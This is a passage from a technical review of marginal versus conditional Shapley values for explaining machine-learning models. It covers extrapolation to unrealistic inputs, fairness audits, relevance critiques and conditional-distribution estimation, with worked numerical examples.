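The marginal rule may be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people judge Shapley explanations in high-stakes work, analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature separately. That variant also breaks the dependence among the absent features, which goes beyond what the causal argument supports, and its clarity doesn't guarantee that its explanations are correct.

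The causal argument leaves open whether a model's outputs are worth averaging when the inputs don't resemble its training data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that the output at implausible combinations of features "holds little practical relevance".

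## What goes wrong when the model is run on unrealistic inputs

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training data, usually by lowering an average error. Inputs that never occur don't enter that average, so two models with the same outputs on the data score equally well, however much their outputs differ elsewhere. A trained model's behaviour off the manifold depends on other things, such as the type of model, its random starting point and any penalty on large coefficients. Sarpong and Commey call this behaviour "extrapolation, not interpretation". Marginal Shapley values nonetheless give the resulting outputs full weight.

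### Models that agree on all the data

Suppose two features are always equal and both have mean 0. Consider the models $f=x_1$ and $g=11x_1-10x_2$. Every real input has the form $(t,t)$, where $g$ gives $11t-10t=t$, the same as $f$, so we can't distinguish the two models using real data. At $(1,1)$, for example, both predict 1.

| | Marginal, $f$ | Marginal, $g$ | Conditional, both |
|---|---|---|---|
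| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |

The marginal rule fills in the absent feature with values that average 0, so the average prediction is 11 when only $x_1$ is known and −10 when only $x_2$ is known. The conditional rule uses the known feature to set the absent one to 1 as well, so either feature alone gives a prediction of 1 in both models.

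The 10 in this example could be any number $c$, because the data do not constrain it. The model $x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ has marginal values $1+c$ and $-c$. A penalty on squared coefficients would select $c=-0.5$ and give each feature 0.5, while a fit without a penalty could return any $c$. In Janzing and colleagues' example with two equal features, the dispute was over which feature should get the credit. Here the marginal values can also be many times larger than the prediction they explain.

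Frye and colleagues state the general argument for $d$ features generated by $k$ hidden quantities, where $d-k$ equations of the form $\Psi(x)=0$ define the data manifold. Each $\Psi$ is zero on real data, so adding a multiple of it to any of the model's inputs doesn't change the output there. With $d$ inputs and $d-k$ equations, this gives a family of models with $d(d-k)$ free parameters, all with the same outputs on the data. Eight features and two hidden quantities would give 48 free parameters. In the example, the equation is $x_1-x_2=0$, and $g$ is $f$ with $10(x_1-x_2)$ added to its first input. Conditional values, computed exactly, are the same for every model in the family, but marginal values generally differ between models.

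Real features seldom satisfy such equations exactly, and the argument weakens as they depart further from them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differed by 0.1, then $f$ and $g$ would typically differ by 1 on real data, and training would easily separate them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differed by 0.001, $f$ and $g$ would differ by 0.01, which a little noise in the outcome could hide. The argument therefore matters most when features are nearly redundant.

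In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, with a term for every pair of features. It was the best of the three models they selected, explaining about 92% of the variance in the test data. For one house, worth 8.8 in the data's units and predicted at 6.0, the property-tax rate got a SHAP value of 448. Across the dataset, the SHAP values for access to highways were as low as about −400. Some of the spliced inputs used to compute the 448 had unrealistic predictions, including one of −1000. A model can thus be accurate on held-out houses and still have marginal values with no sensible relation to its predictions.

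Smaller instabilities appear when analysts retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models of breast cancer data and reports how often two strongly correlated measurements swap order in the SHAP ranking. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", whose correlation is 0.98, the rate is 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For two other pairs it is 42% and 36%. Conditional Shapley values wouldn't necessarily stop the flipping, because they push such features towards equal credit, which leaves their order to chance. But the gap between the two features would then be small, so their order would matter less to a reader.

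Frye and colleagues tested the argument in 2020 on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared it with a second network that made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. Both were right about 85% of the time. They then averaged each feature's Shapley values over the dataset to get its global Shapley value. Sex had a clear marginal value in the first network and zero in the second. The conditional values, which they had to estimate, were similar for the two networks.

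They conclude that the zero hides a dependence on sex, since two models that behave alike must share the same bias. That strictly follows only if the models agree on every input. These two disagreed about roughly 700 people, and even where they agreed on who earns over $50,000, their predicted probabilities could differ. The zero may also correctly reflect which columns the second network relies on, but it is a poor measure of whether the network treats men and women differently. Frye and colleagues and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* also note, citing 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, that marginal explanations can be manipulated to hide a model's bias.

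### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, had already made a related criticism of permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

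One experiment used 200 points with two features whose correlation was 0.9. The outcome was the first feature plus a little noise, so a good model would ignore the second. Random forests nearly did so where there were data, but not in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that fall in the same leaf, or box, as the input. A box that covers an empty corner must also contain some training points, and these may have high values of both features or low values of both. Which points it contains differs from tree to tree, so the forest's average prediction in the corner varies with the second feature. Shuffling a feature moves many points into these corners, which makes an irrelevant feature look important.

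Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind and found that outputs varied much more from one network to another away from the data than near it. An explanation that relies on outputs away from the data therefore partly reflects the randomness of a single training run.

The main simulation had ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, and the other weights ran from 0 to 1.5. With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three features of weight 1, and often above a feature of weight 1.2. The linear models' ranking didn't change.

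Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this simulation and found the inflation again in random forests, but their neural networks gave the correlated features about the same importance as when all the features were independent. These networks had fitted the data almost perfectly, and the true relationship was a weighted sum, which is easy to extrapolate. On the Boston data, they found that extrapolation had little overall effect for their neural network and random forest, although shuffling inflated the network's importance scores for the tax rate and highway access. The harm from unrealistic inputs evidently depends on the fitted model. Linear models can also give misleading results, because correlated features can leave their coefficients badly determined, as in $11x_1-10x_2$, and because terms for pairs of features can produce extreme outputs when splicing creates pairs of values that never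 occur together.

Hooker and Mentch also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. This comparison isolates the effect of extrapolation less well than the simulations do, because a retrained forest can recover some of the lost information from features correlated with temperature. Its accuracy would therefore fall less even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly.

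Computing marginal Shapley values often means running the model on inputs further from the data than those shuffling produces. Shuffling replaces one feature, but Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so on average about half the features in a spliced input come from another data point.

### Outliers explained by the wrong features

The linear tests in the previous section judged attributions by a standard that marginal values meet by construction. Frye and colleagues devised a task with a known answer that comes from neither rule. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For each point, a hidden coin flip gives 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are instead noisy readings of the opposite value. For example, a point might be an outlier because its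 first five features are near 0 while the other fifteen are near 1.

They trained an isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the others. It correctly identified every outlier at each noise level they tried, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.15. Because they had made the data, they could sample from the exact distributions, so a bad estimate could not distort the conditional values. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

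By this standard, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. In one marginal explanation, the seventh feature, which was normal, got more credit than three of the five abnormal ones.

Suppose that, for the outlier with five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, only features 6 to 10 are known. All five are near 1, which is not unusual. The marginal rule takes the other fifteen features from a random data point, and about half the time that point has all its features near 0. The splice then has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, which resembles an outlier, so normal features get credit for an abnormality that the splicing created. The conditional rule nearly always draws the other features near 1 as well, because the five known values indicate that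 the coin showed 1. The forest's outputs confirmed this. When none of the first five features was known, its outputs on conditional draws matched those on real data, but its outputs on many of the splices were typical of outliers.

The standard is strict, since a single normal feature ranked too high makes the whole explanation wrong. Outlier detection is also especially hard for the marginal rule, because these outliers differ from other points only in breaking a correlation, and splicing breaks correlations too. The error rates don't apply to ordinary prediction tasks, but they show that marginal values can misidentify the reason for a model's output even when the model is right about every real point.

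### Negative shares of a model's accuracy

Frye and colleagues calculate each feature's Shapley value for the probability the model gives to the true label, then average it over the data points. These global values add up to the average probability given to the true label, minus what that average would be if the model's predictions were shuffled among the data points. Frye and colleagues therefore interpret a feature's global value as its share of the model's accuracy. A negative share would mean the feature makes the predictions worse.

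They obtained such a value from a simple dataset with a label for death and two yes-or-no features, which one can think of as severe disease and intensive treatment. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment, so treatment and death are positively correlated, but among equally ill patients, treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. For a decision tree that fitted these data exactly, treatment had a negative marginal global value but a positive conditional one.

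Some invented numbers show where the minus sign comes from. Suppose 45% of patients are severely ill and treated intensively, 45% are mildly ill and treated lightly, and each of the other two groups contains 5%. The model gives the true risk of death in every group,

$$f=0.2+0.7\,(\text{severe})-0.1\,(\text{intensive}).$$

When we know only that a patient gets intensive treatment, the marginal rule draws severity from all patients and predicts a risk of death of $0.2+0.35-0.1=45\%$. For light treatment it predicts 55%. But most patients who get intensive treatment are severely ill, and 73% of intensively treated patients die, compared with 27% of those treated lightly. Learning that a patient gets intensive treatment should therefore raise the predicted risk, but the marginal rule lowers it.

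| Global Shapley value | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.217 | 0.140 |
| Treatment | −0.023 | 0.054 |
| Total | 0.194 | 0.194 |

The error in this example comes from the weighting, not from extrapolation, because the model is correct even for the rare groups. Among patients given intensive treatment, the marginal rule counts half as mildly ill, when the true share is a tenth. The −0.023 does reflect the fact that the model predicts lower risk with more treatment. But it is wrong as a share of accuracy, because a model that used severity alone would score slightly lower, at 0.692 instead of 0.694.

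The abalone data introduced earlier, in which lengths and weights are closely related, gave a similar result. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from eight physical features whether an abalone was older than the median age, and it was 78% accurate. One feature had a large negative marginal Shapley value, while the estimated conditional values were all positive.

### Is the response to odd inputs part of the model?

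Defenders of the marginal rule can reply that a model's response to unrealistic inputs is part of the function it computes. On this view, $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ are different functions and should get different explanations. Even *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which develops a conditional method, accepts that the marginal rule has a principled causal meaning, but it treats extrapolation as a real drawback for the questions that conditional values are meant to answer.

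Frye and colleagues answer that marginal values are a poor way to study these responses, because splicing isn't "a controlled study" of how a model depends on its inputs. A controlled test would vary one input over a chosen range while holding the others at stated values. Splicing replaces many inputs at once with another data point's values, and marginal values average the results. In a complex model, that average mixes ordinary responses with erratic ones from regions where nobody trained or tested the model.

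This answer fails for plain weighted sums, where splicing recovers the coefficients exactly, including the 11 and the −10. It is convincing for the Boston regression. The value of 448 is a correct average of what the model computes, but it doesn't help a homeowner understand the prediction of 6.0 or show which odd inputs cause trouble. Anyone worried about typing errors or unfamiliar kinds of houses would learn more by running the model on those cases directly.

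### How often splices are unrealistic, and how much it matters

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, measured how often Shapley calculations produce impossible inputs. They looked for exact rules by which some columns of a table determine another, then counted the coalitions that broke at least one rule. For example, age determines life stage, so an applicant aged 35 can't also be "older". Averaged across five datasets, between 64% and 74% of coalitions broke a rule, depending on how the algorithm sampled them. The share ranged from about 5% for a small table of university students to between 95% and 100% for a standard business database.

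These figures could be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues found many of the rules with a program that searches the data, and they warn that small samples can produce false rules. If no two customers in a table have the same salary, for instance, salary appears to determine every other column. An input also has more chances to break at least one rule when a table has many. The figures could be too low because the count ignores combinations that are very unlikely but not impossible, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 40 kilograms.

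They also measured how much explanations changed when they enforced the rules, by comparing the three top-ranked features before and after. Their distance is 0 if the two sets of three are the same, 0.5 if one feature is replaced, and 1 if the two sets share none. The average distance was 0.45. But rankings also shift by chance, and the average change over all their settings was smaller than their baseline for random changes for Kernel SHAP, though larger for the two other algorithms they tested.

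The share of coalitions that break a rule poorly predicts how much the explanations change. On a dataset of bank customers, 85% to 95% of coalitions broke a rule, and the average distance was 0.30. On German credit records, only about 20% did, but the distance was 0.39. The effect also depends on how the model responds to the impossible inputs, as Lee and colleagues note. They demonstrated this with an artificial model that used only age on real data but gave an extra output whenever age and life stage contradicted each other. Kernel SHAP produced this contradiction in 31.8% of coalitions. As they made the extra output larger, credit moved from age to life stage, although no prediction for a real applicant had changed. An estimated version of the conditional rule still produced the contradiction in 4.8% of coalitions.

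Drawing replacements only from similar cases can still produce unrealistic combinations. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes this approach as an alternative to marginal sampling for a related attribution measure that isn't a Shapley value. The method uses the training points nearest to the explained input, but it measures nearness on only the two features most correlated with the one under study, so the values of the remaining features can be incompatible.

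## What conditional Shapley values measure, and why unused features receive credit

Conditional values avoid the failures just described, but they give credit to features the model doesn't use. Both properties come from the conditional value function, which is the guess at the model's output with the smallest average squared error when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature gets credit for improving that guess, whether or not the model uses it.

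### When the model is as good as the data allow

Frye and colleagues work out what this means for a classifier that has learned its task perfectly. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to label $y$, and suppose it equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S).$$

The product under the integral is the joint probability of $y$ and the absent features, given the known ones. Integrating over the absent features leaves the probability of $y$ given the known features, so the model no longer appears in the formula. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which learning that feature changes the probability of the outcome.

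The same holds for numerical outcomes, with $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S]$ in place of the probability. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.9, suppose the outcome is the first feature plus noise. The optimal model is then $f=x_1$, and the 0.9 in the conditional column is the best forecast of the outcome given only that $x_2=1$. The second feature gets 0.45 because it predicts the outcome nearly as well as the first. The marginal rule has no such limit because it requires $p(y\mid x)$ for combinations of features that never occur, where this probability is undefined.

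The limit also explains why the treatment feature in the previous section had a positive conditional share of the model's accuracy and a negative marginal one. For an optimal model, the average of $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ over the data is the average probability that an ideal forecaster who knows only the features in $S$ gives to the true label. Given $x_S$, that average is $\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)^2$. Each $p(y\mid x_S)$ is an average of the probabilities the forecaster would give after learning one more feature, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Learning a feature therefore can't lower the average probability the forecaster gives to the true label, so no global conditional value can be negative.

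Real models don't reach the limit, so $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ differs from $p(y\mid x_S)$ by the model's average error among data points that share the same values for the features in $S$. A constant error cancels out of the Shapley values, but if a model overestimates risk only for one group of people, the features that identify the group get credit for the error. If a model always returns the same number, every feature gets a value of zero, no matter how well the features predict the outcome.

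### Checking the limit by retraining

Frye and colleagues tested the limit on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD. Its ten yes-or-no features recorded whether the person had used other drugs, such as ecstasy or mushrooms. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 different inputs, so the researchers could sample the conditional distributions directly from the data.

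They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 forests in all, and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its coalition. This is close to the older method of Shapley regression values, which needs no rule for filling in absent features. A feature's Shapley value in this game is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the inputs.

These values agreed with the global conditional values of the single original forest, while the marginal values differed. When a model fits well, conditional values can apparently replace retraining. The agreement follows from the formula if all the forests come close to the true probabilities, which is easy with ten yes-or-no features. It is weaker evidence about a model with hundreds of inputs, where the fit is worse and the conditional distributions are themselves estimates.

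### Credit for a feature the model never saw

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows a drawback of measuring information. Chen and colleagues used health survey records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They computed conditional values for the four inputs alone, then again with BMI added to the features being explained. Both calculations treated the features as jointly normal.

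With four features, the conditional values were similar to the marginal ones. When BMI was added as a fifth, it received conditional credit, and the importance of the other features fell relative to it. At least some of their conditional values had to change, because the values must add up to the same difference between the prediction and the average with or without BMI. The other marginal values stayed the same, because BMI's marginal value was zero and adding a dummy player to a game does not change the other players' Shapley values.

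Kumar and colleagues derive the size of the effect when the added feature exactly duplicates another. In the loan model from the first section, for example, suppose the bank also records each applicant's title, Ms or Mr, which always matches gender. The credit record comes first in half the orders without the title, but in only a third with it. In the other two thirds, the applicant's gender is already known from one column or the other. For the woman with good credit, the value of her credit record therefore falls from $\frac12(25.9)+\frac12(9)$ to $\frac13(25.9)+\frac23(9)$.

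| Conditional Shapley value, in percentage points | Two features explained | Title added |
|---|---|---|
| Credit record | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Gender | −27.6 | −12.4 |
| Title | | −12.4 |

The bank's decisions are the same in both columns, but the value for gender has more than halved. Even added together, the values for gender and title don't reach the original −27.6. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore report different numbers, depending on which features the auditors included. If ten features all revealed gender, each would get only about −2.1, and an auditor looking for one large value might miss the discrimination.

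Someone who treats conditional values as measures of information can accept this, because how much we learn from a feature depends on what else we might already know, just as a regression coefficient depends on the other variables in the regression. But the value then describes the model together with a list of features, and nobody can interpret it without the list.

### A sign of proxies, or a false statement about the model

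Chen and colleagues suggest that credit like BMI's can help detect when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developer excluded. Conditional values can reveal this reliance because they can give credit to features outside the model. Chen and colleagues add that a simple analysis of correlations could also find the features that stand in for the excluded one.

The loan model again shows the appeal of conditional values. If the bank deletes the gender column and uses the title instead, every decision stays the same. The marginal value of gender changes from −27.6 to 0 and the −27.6 goes to the title, but the conditional values do not change. An auditor who checked only the marginal value for gender would fail the first model and pass the second. Frye and colleagues make the same argument for any model whose other features determine sex.

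Others object that an explanation should not credit a feature the model ignores. According to Kumar and colleagues, Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical. Changing a patient's recorded BMI would not change the mortality model's prediction, so it is false to say that her BMI raised her predicted risk. Conditional values can support only statements about association, such as "people with her BMI tend to get higher predictions", which may be true.

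Conditional Shapley values also can't establish that a model uses one feature as a stand-in for another. Waist circumference may predict death independently of BMI, and BMI would still get credit. In the moving-company example of Datta and colleagues, gender would get credit because it is correlated with the ability to lift heavy weights, which the employer may have a good reason to consider. Conditional values do not distinguish a legitimate requirement with unequal effects from a disguised use of gender. An auditor can compare the average outputs for men and women directly, without modelling conditional distributions. That comparison enters the conditional value as the step from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(\{\text{gender}\})$, which the Shapley average mixes with other steps.

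Under either rule, a protected feature can have a value of zero even when the model's outputs differ between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives an example in which $x_1$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and the protected feature is $x_2=x_1^2$. The model returns $x_1$. The marginal value of $x_2$ is zero because the model doesn't use it. The conditional value is also zero, because the average output is 0 whether $x_2$ is 1 or 4. But the outputs still depend on $x_2$, since they are ±1 when $x_2=1$ and ±2 when $x_2=4$. If the bank approved everyone with a score above 1.5, it would approve half of the group with $x_2=4$ and none of the group with $x_2=1$.

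Both rules miss this because they compare average scores, and the groups differ in spread. The conditional rule can detect the difference if the auditor explains the decision instead of the score. For the applicant with $x_1=2$, the share approved rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when only $x_2$ is revealed, so $x_2$ gets a conditional value of 1/8, while its marginal value is still zero.

Mougan Navarro's remedy is to look at all the attributions together. A second model, called an inspector, tries to predict a person's protected attribute from the Shapley values of the other features. If it does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently in some respect. Ferrara (2026) includes the same work in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* and explains that this method can detect opposing biases. A model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it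 through another, so the groups' outcomes match although the reasons for them differ.

Mougan Navarro used the inspector to distinguish people recorded as white from those recorded as "other", running it with both kinds of Shapley value on four prediction tasks from US census data: income, employment, moving house and travel time to work. The inspector's score, the chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was about 0.74 for income with both kinds, and the two scores differed by no more than about 0.000001 on any task. Mougan Navarro concludes that differences in individuals' attributions largely vanish when one compares whole distributions of attributions.

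The test was almost certain to give this result because the model and the inspector were both linear. For a linear model, marginal values are rescaled features, and conditional values computed from means and correlations are weighted sums of the same features. A linear inspector can normally extract the same information from either. The inspector's coefficients were also nearly the same size under the two rules, which suggests that the attributions themselves barely differed. It is still unknown whether the choice of rule matters for such audits when the model is nonlinear and the features are strongly correlated.

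Retraining a model can also change which features an audit flags. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers audits that look for proxies by ranking features. If a feature is nearly collinear with both the protected attribute and a legitimate feature, an audit of a single model flags it with probability close to one half. Postcode might rank third in one model and eighth in another trained on the same data, with income taking its place. The paper proposes averaging over many trained models. But the two models may rely on different columns, in which case each audit is right about the model it examined. The average is therefore more useful to a regulator judging the lender's training procedure than to one judging the model in use.

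### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues, who recommended marginal values for a bank's loan decisions, think the choice of rule should depend on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and consider them right for most uses of explainable AI. For scientific discovery, they want attributions that are "true to the data", since researchers care less about the particular model than about the process that generated the data.

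They tested the second case with gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the summed activity of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression whose penalty on the coefficients makes many of them exactly zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values and counted the true genes at each position in the ranking.

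Both rules did better than a random ordering, and the conditional ranking found more true genes than the marginal one. The difference arises because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, which may include a gene that matters. A dropped gene has a marginal value of zero, which puts it at the bottom of the marginal ranking, but it still receives a nonzero conditional value because it gives information about the gene that the Lasso kept.

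Changing the model could give the same benefit. The Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the Lasso's penalty, which spreads weight over correlated genes. With marginal values, it recovered more true genes than the Lasso did, and about as many as the Lasso did with conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues therefore see little reason to compute conditional values for linear models.

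Sharing credit in this way raises the attributions of true genes that the model dropped, but also of genes that have no effect and are merely correlated with a true one. The trade-off was worthwhile here, where the correlations among the genes were real and the response was artificial. In a laboratory, it would be a reasonable way to choose which genes to test next, but the tests would still have to establish which of them affect the response.

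The label "true to the data" is also too strong for conditional values, except in the limit of an optimal model. Otherwise, these values describe how the model behaves on realistic inputs, including its mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to choose between the two rules by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The rules would then agree, and changing one factor wouldn't create unrealistic inputs. They leave open how to find such factors.

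### Is either rule a sound measure of importance?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22" because marginal values depend on unrealistic inputs, while conditional values require a model of how all the features are related, and they also change when the list of features changes.

Chen and colleagues reply that both rules are meaningful when applied to the right question, so having two rules is not a flaw in Shapley values. This answers the catch-22 fairly well, but some of Kumar and colleagues' objections remain even when the features are independent and the rules agree.

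Suppose a model returns the product of $d$ independent features, each with mean 0. If any feature is absent, the expected output is 0, so every coalition except the full one has value 0, and each feature gets $f(x)/d$. At the input $(0.5,4)$, the product is 2 and both features get 1, although the second feature's value may be far more unusual than the first's. An equal split is defensible because neither feature changes the expected output without the other, but the Shapley values then contain no information about the features beyond the model's output.

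Shapley values can also mislead people who want to change their result. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, all of it credited to $x$. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, because $f$ peaks at 1, but they might conclude from their above-average $x$ and its positive Shapley value that they should raise it further. The Shapley value correctly accounts for the difference from the average, but it doesn't show which way to move $x$. No choice of value function for absent features would help, since the model has only one feature.

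Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people understand Shapley values. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuited to be a general measure of importance, and that people should use them only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. This is closer to the position of Chen and colleagues than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both groups would ask an analyst to state a question before computing anything, but they disagree about how often Shapley values would answer it.

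### Irrelevant features under independence

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a separate criticism, using a logical definition of a feature's relevance to a single prediction. A set of features guarantees the prediction if fixing them at their values in the explained input keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature may still change the output for other inputs, so it isn't necessarily unused.

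They found that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. The clearest example is in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). A model has two yes-or-no features and these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At $(1,1)$ the output is 3, and $x_1=1$ alone guarantees it, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 2.5. It becomes 3 when we know only $x_1$ and 3.5 when we know only $x_2$. The Shapley values are therefore

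$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(3-2.5)+\tfrac12(3-3.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(3.5-2.5)+\tfrac12(3-3)=0.5.$$

The feature that settles the prediction gets nothing, and the other gets all the credit.

These averages treat the four inputs as equally likely, an assumption made in all three of the 2023 papers by Huang and Marques-Silva. This assumption makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same result, and the example counts equally against both. The example also doesn't involve unrealistic inputs, since it treats every combination as equally realistic.

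The two methods measure different things. Relevance concerns which features guarantee an output of 3, while the Shapley values divide the difference between 3 and the average output of 2.5. Learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output if $x_1$ is unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence of the Shapley values but say they cannot imagine a meaning for such values that wouldn't mislead people. They are right about readers who want to know what they would have to change to get a different output, because changing $x_2$ alone would leave the output at 3.

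Part of the problem comes from treating class labels as quantities. The outputs 0, 3 and 4 are names of classes, so their averages depend on how the classes are numbered. If we instead explain whether the model predicts class 3, the four outputs become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the Shapley values become 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, which matches the features' relevance.

In models with yes-or-no outputs, renumbering doesn't remove the conflict, but the conflict can look harmless. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such conflicts exist for any number of features above two or three. One of its examples outputs 1 if $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. A lender might use this rule to require an income and either collateral or a guarantor. An applicant with a guarantor, but no income or collateral, is refused. The lack of income guarantees the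 refusal, so the other two features are irrelevant. Their Shapley values are −0.042 for the missing collateral and +0.083 for the guarantor, compared with −0.417 for the missing income. Many people would consider these values a fair summary of the application.

Huang and Marques-Silva measured how often the conflict occurs in two published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs, or 19.7%. In a textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened for 82 of 486 inputs, or 16.8%. The 768 inputs are all possible combinations of the meningitis tree's nine features, so the 19.7% figure gives rare or impossible patients the same weight as typical ones, and the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

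The same group has since attributed the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes value functions that avoid the known conflicts, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one that depends only on whether a coalition guarantees the prediction. If a coalition has value 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the example with outputs 0, 4, 3 and 3 gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 a value of 0. Most SHAP users expect the values to divide the difference between the prediction and the average among the features, and these values no longer do.

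When features are correlated, a feature's relevance can depend on whether unrealistic inputs count. In the earlier example, two features are always equal and the model returns the first. If "guarantees" covers every combination of values, only feature 1 guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But if it covers only combinations that occur, $x_2=1$ also guarantees an output of 1, which makes feature 2 relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance over every combination, which puts their test on the marginal side of the dispute.

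## Estimating the distribution of absent features

The marginal rule can reuse one sample of data points for every coalition and every explained input, but the conditional rule needs a separate distribution for each coalition. Ten features have 1,022 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones, and the distribution for each also depends on the values of the known features. An analyst who has estimated how weight varies with height must still estimate how it varies with age, with height and age together, and so on.

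The most direct estimate averages the model's outputs over the data points that exactly match the input being explained on the known features. This worked for the drug-use survey in the previous section, which had only ten yes-or-no features. Chen and colleagues note that the estimate becomes exact with unlimited data, but that hardly anyone in a real dataset will match a precise measurement such as a height of 5.879 feet.

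Accepting near matches helps only while few features are known. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 points with independent, normally distributed features, and the input being explained has the average value of every feature. About 160 points lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of it on any given feature, about 13 on any given two, and about one on any given three.

If each feature value of the explained input is unique in the data, the input is its own only exact match for every nonempty coalition $S$, so $v(S)=f(x)$. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and the average $v(\emptyset)$, and the later ones get nothing. Since every feature comes first equally often, all $d$ features get $\frac1d\bigl(f(x)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)$, regardless of how the model uses them.

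### Normal distributions, copulas and similar cases

In 2019, Aas and colleagues proposed four ways around this. All four keep Kernel SHAP's regression and change only how each coalition's value is estimated.

Their simplest method treats the features as jointly normal (Gaussian). It estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data and splits both into blocks for the known features $S$ and the absent features $\bar S$. Given $x_S$, the absent features are then also jointly normal, with mean and covariance

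$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

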